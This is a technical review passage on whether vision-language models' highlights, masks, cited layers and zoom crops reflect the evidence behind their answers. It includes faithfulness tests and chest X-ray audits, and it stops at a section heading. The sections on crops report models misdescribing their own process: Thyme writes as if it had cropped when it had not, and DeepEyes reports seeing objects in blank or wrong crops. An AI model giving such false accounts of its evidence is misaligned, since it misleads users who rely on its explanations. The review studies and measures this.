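GPT-5.4-Thinking with SAM3 had the highest GROVE score of the 14 systems tested. In each of the top three systems, a VLM writes the answer and a text prompt for the evidence, and SAM3, a separate segmentation model, draws the mask from that prompt. VRT-RL scored highest among the models built for grounding.

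Nasr Azadani and colleagues conclude that correct answers and accurate masks often occur on different samples. In their examples, several systems correctly answered that some stained-glass windows were circular but marked irrelevant regions. Others marked a blue vehicle accurately but said it was to the right of a truck rather than ahead of it.

The averages, however, mostly show that the masks are poor. On the 843 samples with evidence in the image, Gemini 3 with SAM3 answered 70.34% correctly but had a mean mask score of 13.75%. Its overall mask score is higher only because it scored 92.04% on the samples without evidence, where returning no mask is correct. A system that often fails to return any mask would show the same pattern. A bad mask from these pipelines may also be SAM3's error, so it doesn't prove that the VLM relied on the wrong region.

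### Citing evidence without drawing it

Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, avoid the drawing problem by using 93 scenes already split into layers, one for the background and the others for individual objects. They wrote 300 questions about these scenes. In one condition, the model receives the complete image and all the numbered layers, answers the question, and lists the layers that support its answer.

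Eleven open models answered 58.7% of the questions correctly on average. They cited exactly the annotated layers in 14.1% of cases and got both the answer and the citation right in only 9.0%. The best closed model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, answered 88.3% correctly and got both right in 47.4%. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since a single missing layer counts as failure. Gemini's citations were rarely wrong (97.1% precision) but often incomplete. The open models' precision was 56.9%, and they sometimes cited layers that did not exist.

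Dividing the joint figure of 9.0 by 14.1 shows that the open models answered correctly about 64% of the time when they cited exactly the right layers, compared with 59% overall. The difference would probably be larger if the models had worked from the layers they cited. Sai Teja and colleagues caution that the cited layers may not reflect a model's internal reasoning.

The timing of the answers gives more direct evidence. When the layers arrived over several turns, the open models' accuracy was 42.0%. It fell to 27.0% when a correct answer counted only if its supporting layers had already arrived. More than a third of the correct answers came before the evidence that would justify them. The models may have relied on a language prior, guessed correctly or used clues in other layers.

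All thirteen models did worse when they were shown only the layers that a person needs to answer the question than when they were shown the complete image. The open models' accuracy fell from 60.4% to 45.5%. Part of the loss may come from the unusual look of an object alone on an empty canvas, but a region that is sufficient for a person may also not be sufficient for the model.

### Thinking with images

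A VLM can also use its own highlight as new input. OpenAI popularised this approach, called "thinking with images", with its o3 model in 2025. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner are open models of this kind, both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to call a zoom tool. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, write the resulting sequence, or trajectory, as

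$$\tau = (z_1, v_1, z_2, v_2, \dots, z_K, v_K, z_{K+1}, \hat{y})$$

where each $z$ is a piece of text, each $v$ is a crop, and $\hat{y}$ is the final answer.

In one example from V\*, the benchmark of small details in large photographs, DeepEyes receives a photograph and the multiple-choice question "What is the color of the cart?" Before calling the zoom tool, it writes $z_1$, which describes a cart with a green body and green handles and concludes that the answer is option D, green.

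The call is short structured text that names the tool and gives the corners of a box. The model predicts these coordinates one token at a time, just as it predicts words. A program outside the model then cuts the box out of the photograph and returns it as a new image, $v_1$. The vision encoder turns this crop into visual tokens, which are added to the sequence after $z_1$. A small object may cover only a few tokens in the full photograph but many more in the crop, so zooming can add detail.

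The model then writes $z_2$ with access to the photograph, the question, its earlier text and the crop. It either requests another crop or gives its final answer. An answer of "green" could come from the crop, the full photograph or the sentence in $z_1$. In this trajectory, the answer was already in the text before the crop existed, but a user who sees a close-up of the cart followed by "green" will naturally take the close-up as the reason.

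A crop has an advantage over a mask returned with the answer because it enters the model's later computation and can therefore affect the answer. An experimenter can also replace the crop and see whether the answer changes.

### Whether the crop shows the evidence

The simplest check is whether the crops contain the object the question is about. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, gave GPT-4o each question from V\* with a crop the tested model had made, and asked it to judge this. Among correct answers, at least one crop contained the object in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. The rate for a third model, Thyme, was below 10%, mostly because it rarely called the cropping tool. It often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had not made one.

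Hou and colleagues call a crop faithful if it contains the object, but in the terms used here it is only relevant, because the answer may still have come from the full photograph. Checking the crops for the object is more informative when the check fails, because if every crop missed the object and the answer was still correct, the crops didn't supply the evidence.

CodeV makes its crops by writing short Python programs. During training, it received one reward for a correct final answer and another from a judge model for crops that showed something useful for the question. In its developers' own evaluation, CodeV produced relevant crops more often than the other models, which is unsurprising because the training reward and the evaluation measure nearly the same thing.

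### Replacing the crop

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered finished trajectories and had the model answer again. In one test, they replaced each crop with a different part of the photograph that overlapped the original box by less than 10%, and left the text unchanged. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V\* and on HR-Bench 8K, another benchmark with very large images. Liu and colleagues trained the model in the last row themselves.

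| Model | V\*: text altered | V\*: crops replaced | HR-Bench 8K: text altered | HR-Bench 8K: crops replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues' model | −17.80 | −3.66 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

All the effects of altering the text were statistically significant, but only one effect of replacing the crops (−3.66) was. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the visual evidence in their reasoning.

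The altered text is a stronger intervention than the replacement crop, though, because it supports a specific wrong answer, whereas the crop is just uninformative and the full photograph is still available. As with the two red mugs, removing one source of evidence changes little because another remains. In a trajectory with several crops, the text that the model wrote after seeing the earlier ones also remains, so the answer can still follow from a description of a crop that has been replaced. A crop that shows the object in a wrong colour would be a fairer match for the altered text.

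Changes in accuracy also hide some changes in answers, because a wrong answer that becomes correct cancels out a correct one that becomes wrong. The small effects therefore show that accuracy on these benchmarks barely depends on having the right crop at the end, but they don't rule out that the crops had an influence earlier in the process. Liu and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic probe rather than strict causal identification, which seems right.

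Counting changed answers instead of comparing accuracy would avoid the cancellation. But if an answer stays the same after the replacement, the count can't show whether the model ignored the crop or the crop repeated what the photograph already showed.

### Answers written before the first crop

Zhao and colleagues used a judge model to check whether the text written before the first tool call on V\* questions stated or clearly implied an answer, and whether the final answer was the same. DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of questions, and its final answer matched in 95.2% of those.

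In a second test, they replaced the first crop with either a crop centred on the object in question or a random crop without it, then read the model's next response.

| Model | Answer before first crop | Kept, among those | Reports the object in a crop without it | Denies the object in a crop that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 88.0% | 95.2% | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 21.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 2.3% |
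| CodeV | 8.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues' model) | 20.4% | 89.5% | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes is correct on more than 80% of V\* questions with or without the tool, so most of its early answers were probably right. A crop that confirms a right answer should leave it unchanged, so the 95.2% can't show whether DeepEyes checked its answer against the crop.

The replaced crops are better evidence on this point. DeepEyes's output described the object as visible in nearly every crop that did not contain it, and in 98.0% of cases when the crop was completely black, so this output is not a reliable check of what the crop contains. Given both results, it is hard to treat DeepEyes's crops as the source of its answers on V\*.

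Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that early answers don't explain the other models' failures. Pixel-Reasoner wrote an answer before the first crop for only about a fifth of the questions, yet it reported the object in more than half of the random crops and in 95.1% of the black ones. CodeV hardly ever answered early and made the opposite error, usually reporting that the object was not visible even when the crop was centred on it, and then zooming again. Training had taught CodeV to crop the right region but not to report correctly what the crop showed. CodeV's 100% in the table is also based on only about 16 cases, 8.2% of the benchmark's 191 questions.

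Both tests depend on what the model writes. A model may have settled on an answer internally without stating it, so 8.2% is a lower limit on early commitment. A false statement about a crop also doesn't prove that the crop had no effect on the final answer. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the replaced images, so judging errors are a minor concern.

Removing the tool shows how much it helps on average. On V\*, accuracy was 81.8% with the tool and 83.8% without it for DeepEyes, 82.5% and 79.9% for Pixel-Reasoner, and 80.6% and 77.7% for CodeV. The crops added at most about three points. These averages could still hide some questions where a crop was decisive and others where it misled the model.

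### Training a model to depend on its crops

Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both blame the training. If the reward depends on a correct final answer, or just on the presence of a crop, a model that can answer from the full photograph can ignore the crop without losing any reward. Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes and tested the model during the process. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. When a crop did not contain the object, the share of cases in which the model still reported seeing it rose from 51.7% to 100%.

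Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that their model earned more when a separate VLM could answer the question from the crops alone, and more still if the crops were small. Without the incentive for small crops, the model learned to crop very large regions, sometimes the entire image. With both incentives, GPT-4o could answer 75.92% of the V\* questions from the model's crops, compared with 40.98% for Pixel-Reasoner. However, this measures whether the crops are sufficient for GPT-4o, rather than for the model that gave the answer. The effect of replacing the crops grew much less, from −1.64 to −3.66 points.

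Zhao and colleagues changed the questions instead. Before each training step, they measured the current model's accuracy with the image $I$ alone and with the correct crops $V^+$ added, and kept a question $q$ only if the crops helped by at least a set margin $\delta$:

$$\mathrm{acc}(I, V^+, q) - \mathrm{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

About 23% of the questions checked passed. Another reward encouraged the model to answer without the tool when it could do so reliably. The resulting model, FaithTwI, scored 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K with the tool and 71.5% without it, so on average its crops contribute to its answers. When the first crop missed the object, FaithTwI detected the miss and zoomed again in 92.4% of cases, while DeepEyes continued as if the crop contained the object in 90.9%.

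The selection of questions is only part of the reason for this. Before the reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 example trajectories in which the text describes each crop and states whether the object is visible, which is what their test measures. Without these examples, the model reported the object in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it. With the examples but without the selection and the extra reward, it did so in 7.4%, already close to the full method's 2.2%. Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K, however, fell from 77.3% to 71.9% without the selection and the reward. The examples seem to have taught the model to describe its crops correctly, while the selection and the reward made the crops more useful for answering.

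## Testing whether a highlight tracks the model's answer

Replacing a highlighted crop with another part of the photograph can show whether the answer depended on that crop. Similar tests exist for heatmaps, boxes and masks, whichever method made them. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, because its result can make the others pointless.

### Blank and swapped images

The first test takes two extra runs. The experimenter asks the same question with a plain grey image, then with a different photograph, and records the score of the original answer each time. In the mug example, "red" has a probability of 0.80 with the original photograph and 0.20 with the grey image, so the image contributes a difference of 0.60 for the highlight to localize. If "red" had stayed at 0.80 without the photograph, the answer would have come from the question, even if the map sharply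 highlighted the mug.

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) turns this test into two rates for VLMs that read chest X-rays. Text-only agreement is the share of questions for which the answer stays the same when a grey image replaces the X-ray. Swap sensitivity is the share for which the answer changes when another patient's X-ray is used instead. On 2,499 questions about whether a finding is present, MedGemma-4B had a text-only agreement of 66.4% and a swap sensitivity of 30.8%. For the larger MedGemma-27B, the rates were 85.0% and 19.6%. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this as a sign that the larger model relies more on language priors.

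That may be true, but the two rates can't establish it for yes/no questions. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a model reads every X-ray perfectly but answers "no" when given a grey image. Its text-only agreement is 90%, and swapping in a random X-ray changes its answer in only 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, so this perfect reader's rates are much like MedGemma-27B's. It is better to swap in an image with a different correct answer, as in the image pairs of VQA v2, and to record probabilities as well as answers.

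### Deletion and insertion curves

If the answer does need the image, the next step is to check whether the highlight ranks the regions correctly. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two curves for this. For the deletion curve, the experimenter removes regions from the most to the least highlighted and records the answer's probability after each step. A good ranking makes it drop early, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the regions in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. With $n$ equal steps and scores $s_0, \dots, s_n$, the area is

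$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

The attention weights in the mug example rank the regions as A (the mug), B (the laptop), C (the second red mug) and D (the window). Random masking ranked C second. These are the curves for both orders, assuming as before that the window makes no difference in any combination missing from the first section's table:

| Regions removed or added | Deletion: A, B, C, D | Deletion: A, C, B, D | Insertion: A, B, C, D | Insertion: A, C, B, D |
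|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Area | 0.488 | 0.400 | 0.680 | 0.675 |

Both areas average 0.565 over all possible orders, so both rankings are better than chance. Only the deletion curve clearly separates them, because it shows that the second mug keeps the answer at "red" after the first is removed. On the insertion curve, the first mug has already raised the probability to 0.65, and the second adds little.

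The area has no fixed meaning. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier stops recognizing the bird at all. This interpretation works when the probability starts near 1 and falls abruptly to about 0. It doesn't work in the mug example, where the probability of "red" starts at 0.80 and never falls below 0.20, and even the best possible deletion order has an area of 0.400. Areas can therefore be used to compare methods on the same model and questions, but a lower area on another dataset may only mean that the model was less confident there.

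### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A box or a mask has no ranking inside it, so it gives no curve. Two measurements are enough to test it. Let $f(I)$ be the probability of the original answer with the full image, $f(I \setminus R)$ the probability with the highlighted region $R$ removed, and $f(R)$ the probability with only that region left:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(I) - f(I \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency gap} = f(I) - f(R)$$

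High comprehensiveness means the highlight contains evidence the model needed, and a low sufficiency gap means it contains enough for the model to keep its answer. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) calls the sufficiency gap "sufficiency", which is confusing because lower values are better. To score a heatmap, researchers compute each measure at several highlight sizes and average the results. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) used both measures on Up-Down and LXMERT, with highlights made up of the top 10%, 25% and 50% of the detected boxes.

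For a highlight on A, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 and the sufficiency gap is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. Deleting A leaves the answer as "red". A highlight on both mugs has a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency gap of 0.05. This second highlight is better on both measures, although a person reading the question would call the second mug irrelevant. Reich and colleagues apply the same two operations to regions that annotators chose, which instead tests whether the model relies on the right evidence.

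EAGLE, the greedy search that Chen and colleagues proposed, maximises 1 plus comprehensiveness minus the sufficiency gap, so such a method is almost guaranteed to score well on these measures. A random search with the same number of model runs is a useful control. Hase and colleagues compared several explanation methods for text classifiers on equal budgets, including the popular LIME and integrated gradients, and only their own local search consistently did better than random search.

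### Random regions of equal size

These numbers need to be compared with those for random regions. Removing B, C or D causes drops of 0.05, 0.02 and 0, which average about 0.02, and keeping only one of these regions leaves an average sufficiency gap of 0.48. A's comprehensiveness of 0.10 and sufficiency gap of 0.15 are good by comparison. On an image where removing any region of that size caused a drop of 0.10, the same comprehensiveness would not distinguish A from a random region.

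The random regions should have the same area and fill as the highlight and a similar shape, and they should not overlap it. For a single question, if $m$ of $N$ random regions lower the score at least as much as the highlight does, the chance that a randomly chosen region would do as well as the highlight is about $(m+1)/(N+1)$. It takes at least 19 random regions to bring this down to 5%. In a test over many questions, a few random regions per question are enough. *AnswerMap*'s comparison of methods included such a control.

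### The polarity test

A region can affect an answer by making it less likely. Suppose the desk also held a blue mug, and removing it raised "red" from 0.80 to 0.86. The model might well attend to that mug while choosing between the two colours. The mug's attention weight would be positive, like all the others, and most viewers would take the bright spot as a reason for "red".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They took the region $x^*$ with the largest weight $w(x^*)$, ignoring its sign, removed it, and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted answer $\hat{y}$:

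$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}, \qquad \text{violation} = \mathbb{1}\left[\,w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C < 0\,\right]$$

For the blue mug, $\Delta C$ is −0.06 and the weight is positive, so the result is a violation. The table gives their averages for VisualBERT and LXMERT, the transformers that they tested on VQA:

| Method | Violations | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
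|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 46.1% | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| Attention in the last layer | 45.4% | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.190 | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 28.7% | 0.145 | 0.127 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers (Chefer and colleagues) | 21.2% | 0.093 | 0.318 |

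Raw attention was much better than random scores at finding regions that matter, but hardly better at finding regions that support the answer. This doesn't show up in the usual measures because they remove many regions together, so one wrong region at the top has little effect on the score. Gradients helped because they have a sign. On VQA v2, raw attention had a violation rate of 40%, which fell to 27% when Liu and colleagues multiplied the weights by only the sign of the gradient, and to 6% with the full gradient. The rate also depends on the model, and integrated gradients had only 4% violations on Up-Down.

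The test counts a change of −0.0001 the same as one of −0.3. In a model with dozens of overlapping boxes, removing one box often changes almost nothing, and the sign of such a small change is close to random. A violation rate near 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the highlighted regions opposed the answer. Reporting violations only for changes above some minimum size would separate real opposition from noise. These results also come from models from 2019 and earlier. They are a good reason to run the test on a current VLM, but they don't show what its violation rate would be.

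### Resetting the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two checks that change the model and keep the image the same. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output down, and recomputes the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the model learned. The second trains a copy of the model on the same images with shuffled labels. The copy can only memorise its training set, so if its maps look like the real model's, the maps reflect the images and not what the real model learned about the labels.

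Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks on image classifiers. Guided Backpropagation, which makes crisp and convincing maps, kept outlining the same objects after the upper layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no learned model.

For a VLM, the experimenter has to keep the target answer fixed at "red", because a reset model writes nonsense. The first check then takes little compute, and part of the result is known in advance for attention maps. A map read from layer 14 of a 32-layer model depends only on the first 14 layers, so resetting the other 18 turns the answer into noise but leaves the map unchanged. The map may still show where information entered, but it can't reflect what the later layers did with it. The label check is rarely practical for a VLM because it requires training the whole model again.

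Passing these checks is weak evidence that a highlight tracks the model's answer, because a map that changes completely when the weights change may still have marked the wrong region. The checks can rule a method out, but they can't replace a deletion test.

### When the model reacts to the mask

Deletion tests also have a weakness, because blanking out a region makes the photograph unlike most of the model's training images. Blanking out random regions of equal size for comparison controls for only part of this effect.

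Researchers disagree about what is wrong with unfamiliar inputs. A common objection is that one can't tell whether the drop comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for a given trained model, since the experimenter replaced the region and the prediction changed. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things that shouldn't affect an explanation. In their example, a text classifier is trained on single words and tested with a special mask token in place of the word. The classifier never saw that token in training, so its output for it depends mostly on the network's initial weights. A network trained from another random seed could give a different explanation, even if it had learned the same things from the data.

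Their remedy is to add to each training batch a masked copy of every example, with 50–95% of its parts removed at random and the label unchanged. On six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

Ying and colleagues did the same with Up-Down on CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes with exact masks for the relevant objects. The ordinary model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly with all the boxes, but only 48.8% with just the relevant ones. When the model was trained with random boxes removed, it answered 71.7% correctly with all the boxes and 73.6% with only the relevant ones. This training never indicated which boxes were relevant, so much of the ordinary model's drop in accuracy probably came from the unfamiliar input rather than from reliance on something outside the relevant objects.

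This is the clearest evidence that masking can mislead in VQA, but the remedy produces a new model, and testing that model doesn't explain the answers of the baseline already in use. Two related approaches have similar limits. ROAR retrains a model on data without the highlighted parts, which evaluates a highlighting method over a whole dataset but not its highlight for a single answer. EVAL-X trains a separate model to judge the masked inputs, and that model may rely on different evidence than the original does.

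When a model can't be retrained, the practical choice is to repeat the test with several ways of hiding a region, such as filling it with grey, blurring it or removing its visual tokens. If hiding the highlighted region affects the answer more than hiding random regions under every method, the result is unlikely to be due to the odd look of one fill. But all the methods may produce inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

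A more realistic fill isn't always better. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared black boxes with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible tissue. They used each fill to find the part of the anatomy with the most influence on the answer. The regions found with black boxes had a 37.9% overlap with the reference boxes, compared with 32.3% for inpainting, even though the team had selected the reference cases with the same inpainting model. Inpainting may leave traces of a finding or introduce something new.

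### A chest X-ray audit

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, combined several of these tests in a three-axis audit of medical VLMs. They tested MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, the X-ray model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. As positive controls, they used Grad-CAM highlights from two image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. They concluded that the VLMs' heatmaps are "reassuring but not faithful".

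The first axis compares attention with boxes that radiologists drew on 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset. The attention came from the last text token, averaged over all heads in layers 10–20. For the base MedGemma, the coverage score was 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for shifted copies, 0.052 for random boxes further away and 0.048 for random boxes of other sizes. Coverage was therefore lower for the annotated findings than for arbitrary places, and this held for all nine groups of layers tried. However, the audit averaged over heads instead of selecting localization heads, and earlier sections gave reasons to expect poor maps from such averages.

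The second axis uses exact outlines of findings on 643 images from CheXlocalize. The best VLM method placed 21.4% of its highlight inside the outlines, close to the 20.9% for one of the classifier controls. That was about three times the 7.3% for attention rollout, which did no better than shuffled maps. Raw attention from all three MedGemma versions also beat its shuffled control, by 4 to 7 percentage points. On this axis the VLM maps look imprecise, which is a milder failure than on the first.

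For the third axis, they divided each PadChest image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches (8 × 8 for Qwen3-VL), covered one patch at a time, and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. They then computed the rank correlation between these drops and the attention weights.

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Occlusion effect inside the radiologists' box | Attention inside the box |
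|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, base | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, according to the audit, which takes the figure from the pair's earlier work. *PSF-Med* also excluded LLaVA-RAD's PadChest results because the model answered "yes" almost regardless of the question. Occlusion effects for such a model are tiny, and a rank correlation doesn't reflect their size. The correlations alone would therefore make LLaVA-RAD look like the model with the most faithful attention, which is why the blank-image test comes first.

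The negative correlations are statistically clear but very small. A correlation of −0.098 accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks, so attention is better described as unrelated to the occlusion effects than as opposed to them. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the MedGemma versions were slightly positive, between +0.053 and +0.061.

It is also unclear how good a standard the occlusion map is. One patch covers 1/256 of the image, and an enlarged heart is still visible when one patch of it is grey. Maps from random masking, another way of measuring the effect of hiding regions, had a correlation of only about 0.01 with the single-patch effects. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to the models' weak response to random masks. If so, both measurements contain little signal, and a low correlation with attention could be partly due to the occlusion map.

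A positive control would settle this, but the audit doesn't report one. It claims in its overview figure's caption and its conclusion that the classifiers pass on all three axes, but its table of occlusion results contains only VLMs, and another caption bases the classifiers' success on the CheXlocalize outlines. No published correlation shows that a good heatmap would have passed the third axis. The audit did run an insertion test on DenseNet, and the area was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. That difference of 0.024 is statistically significant, but no larger than the audit's limit for the VLMs' differences, which is also 0.024.

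The audit's most convincing result comes from a deletion test on CheXagent, another X-ray model. On VinDr-CXR, the model relied on the region radiologists had boxed. Covering that region with grey lowered the answer's margin by 0.568 more than covering a random region of the same size, and with blur the difference was 0.692. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, which could be chance, so there is no clear sign that the model relied on the annotated region there.

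### How far the medical results carry

The model may not have used the region that a radiologist marked, so low overlap alone doesn't show that a heatmap is unfaithful. Xiong and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly, and where editing the annotated finding out of the X-ray changed the answer but editing the background did not. This left 3,940 cases across six vision-language models. None of the 11 existing methods they tested located the regions reliably. Gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap of the 11 on one dataset, 39.2%, but it covered 99.9% of the annotated area and only 39.3% of what it marked was inside that area, which is roughly what marking the whole image would score. Choosing a better cut-off for occlusion maps raised their average overlap from 20.4% to 25.8%. Xiong and colleagues' own method reached 37.9%.

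This result supports the audit's general conclusion with a better standard of comparison. However, only 2.3% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B passed every filter, so the result applies to unusual cases in which the model clearly depended on one annotated region.

Neither study shows that heatmaps fail as much on everyday photographs. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared models' attention with annotated regions on medical images and on photographs from the COCO dataset. For every medical VLM they tested, attention matched the annotated regions less well on the medical images. The general-purpose LLaVA-1.5 showed the same gap, and the medical models did well on photographs, so the difficulty lies largely in the images. The comparison covers only where attention falls, and there is no equivalent for how much each region influences the answer.

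The overlap figures from chest X-rays should therefore not be applied to questions about mugs and laptops, but the order of the tests and the need for a control that can pass both carry over. A correlation like LLaVA-RAD's could arise with any VLM that answers from the question rather than the image. The resulting map would look even more convincing on photographs, where attention often falls on the right object.

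## Comparing highlights with regions people mark, and training models to use those regions

The chest X-ray studies compared heatmaps with boxes that radiologists had drawn. For everyday photographs, researchers have asked ordinary people to mark similar regions or taken regions from existing object annotations. They use these regions to score the plausibility of highlights and to train models, hoping the models will rely on the right parts of the image. Researchers have disputed since 2020 whether this training works.

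### How people mark regions

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers a blurred photograph and a question. The workers sharpened the parts they needed to see by rubbing the mouse over them, and these strokes became a heatmap. The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT, covers 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions from the VQA dataset.

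Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and checked each one by asking other people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. In the first version, the workers had to find the answer themselves and often stopped too early. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible might uncover two, answer "2" and miss a third. Other people answered 75.2% of the questions correctly from these images. In the second version, the workers knew the correct answer and were told to sharpen as little as possible. Accuracy rose to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% for the original photographs. In the third version, the workers also saw the sharp photograph, and accuracy fell to 71.2%.

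The version that scored 78.7% gave the best maps. They mark regions that are nearly sufficient for a person to answer the question, although the blurred background still shows the layout of the scene. They don't show which regions are necessary. For the question "What animal is present in the picture?", Das and colleagues point out that any larger region containing the cat is also sufficient. Because the workers already knew the answer, the maps record what they thought someone else would need to see.

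In the GQA dataset, people don't have to mark regions for each question, because the questions come from templates filled in from a scene graph. The scene graph lists the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. A question generated from the entries for a mug and a laptop comes with pointers to the boxes around both. These pointers identify the objects in the question precisely, but they can leave out other objects that would support the same answer.

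### Scoring the match

The simplest score, the pointing game, depends only on whether the brightest point of a highlight lies inside the marked region. Another score is the share of the highlight's total value that falls inside the region. If people marked the mug A and the laptop B in the running example, the attention weights would score 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. This number means little without the region's size, because a uniform map would also score 0.75 if A and B covered three quarters of the picture.

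Rank correlation uses the whole map. Das and colleagues shrink both maps to a 14 × 14 grid, rank the cells of each, and compare the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and there are $n$ cells without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. A tiny amount of random noise added to the human map breaks ties, and the result is averaged over three trials.

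Suppose people mark A most strongly, then B, and leave the second red mug C and the window D unmarked. The attention weights rank the regions A, B, C, D. Their correlation with the human ranking is 1.0 or 0.8, depending on how the tie between C and D is broken, or 0.9 on average. Random masking ranked the regions A, C, B, D, which gives 0.8 or 0.4, or 0.6 on average. But the order from random masking did better on the deletion curve, so it describes the model better even though it agrees less with people. This happens because the second mug supports the model's answer, while people consider it irrelevant.

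### Early attention maps compared with people

Das and colleagues compared the human maps with the attention of two VQA models and with a saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a photograph freely for three seconds. The saliency model doesn't receive the question.

| Map | Correlation with human maps | Correlation after the control for centre bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
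| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |

Hierarchical Co-Attention was the most accurate VQA model at the time, but its attention matched people's much less well than the saliency model's maps, which don't depend on the question. Much of the saliency model's lead came from favouring the centre of the image. People wrote the VQA questions while looking at the photographs, and they probably asked mostly about prominent objects, which tend to be in the middle. A fixed map that is brightest at the centre had a correlation of 0.877 with the saliency maps and 0.458 with the human maps. It would therefore have matched the human maps better than both VQA models did, and better than Grad-CAM, which scored 0.136 on the VQA-HAT validation questions.

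To control for this bias, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the central map. On the remaining questions, the saliency model's correlation with human maps fell below zero, and question-level attention scored higher. They call this promising, but the selection guarantees much of the saliency model's fall, since a map that resembles the central map will match poorly with human maps chosen for not resembling it. Question-level attention staying clearly above zero is more informative. Even so, its correlation of 0.114 is weak, and the conclusion that these models did not attend to the same regions as people still holds.

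The more accurate VQA model's attention also matched people's slightly better, but a difference of 0.015 between only two models is weak evidence about whether accuracy and human-like attention go together.

### A test with only the relevant or only the irrelevant objects

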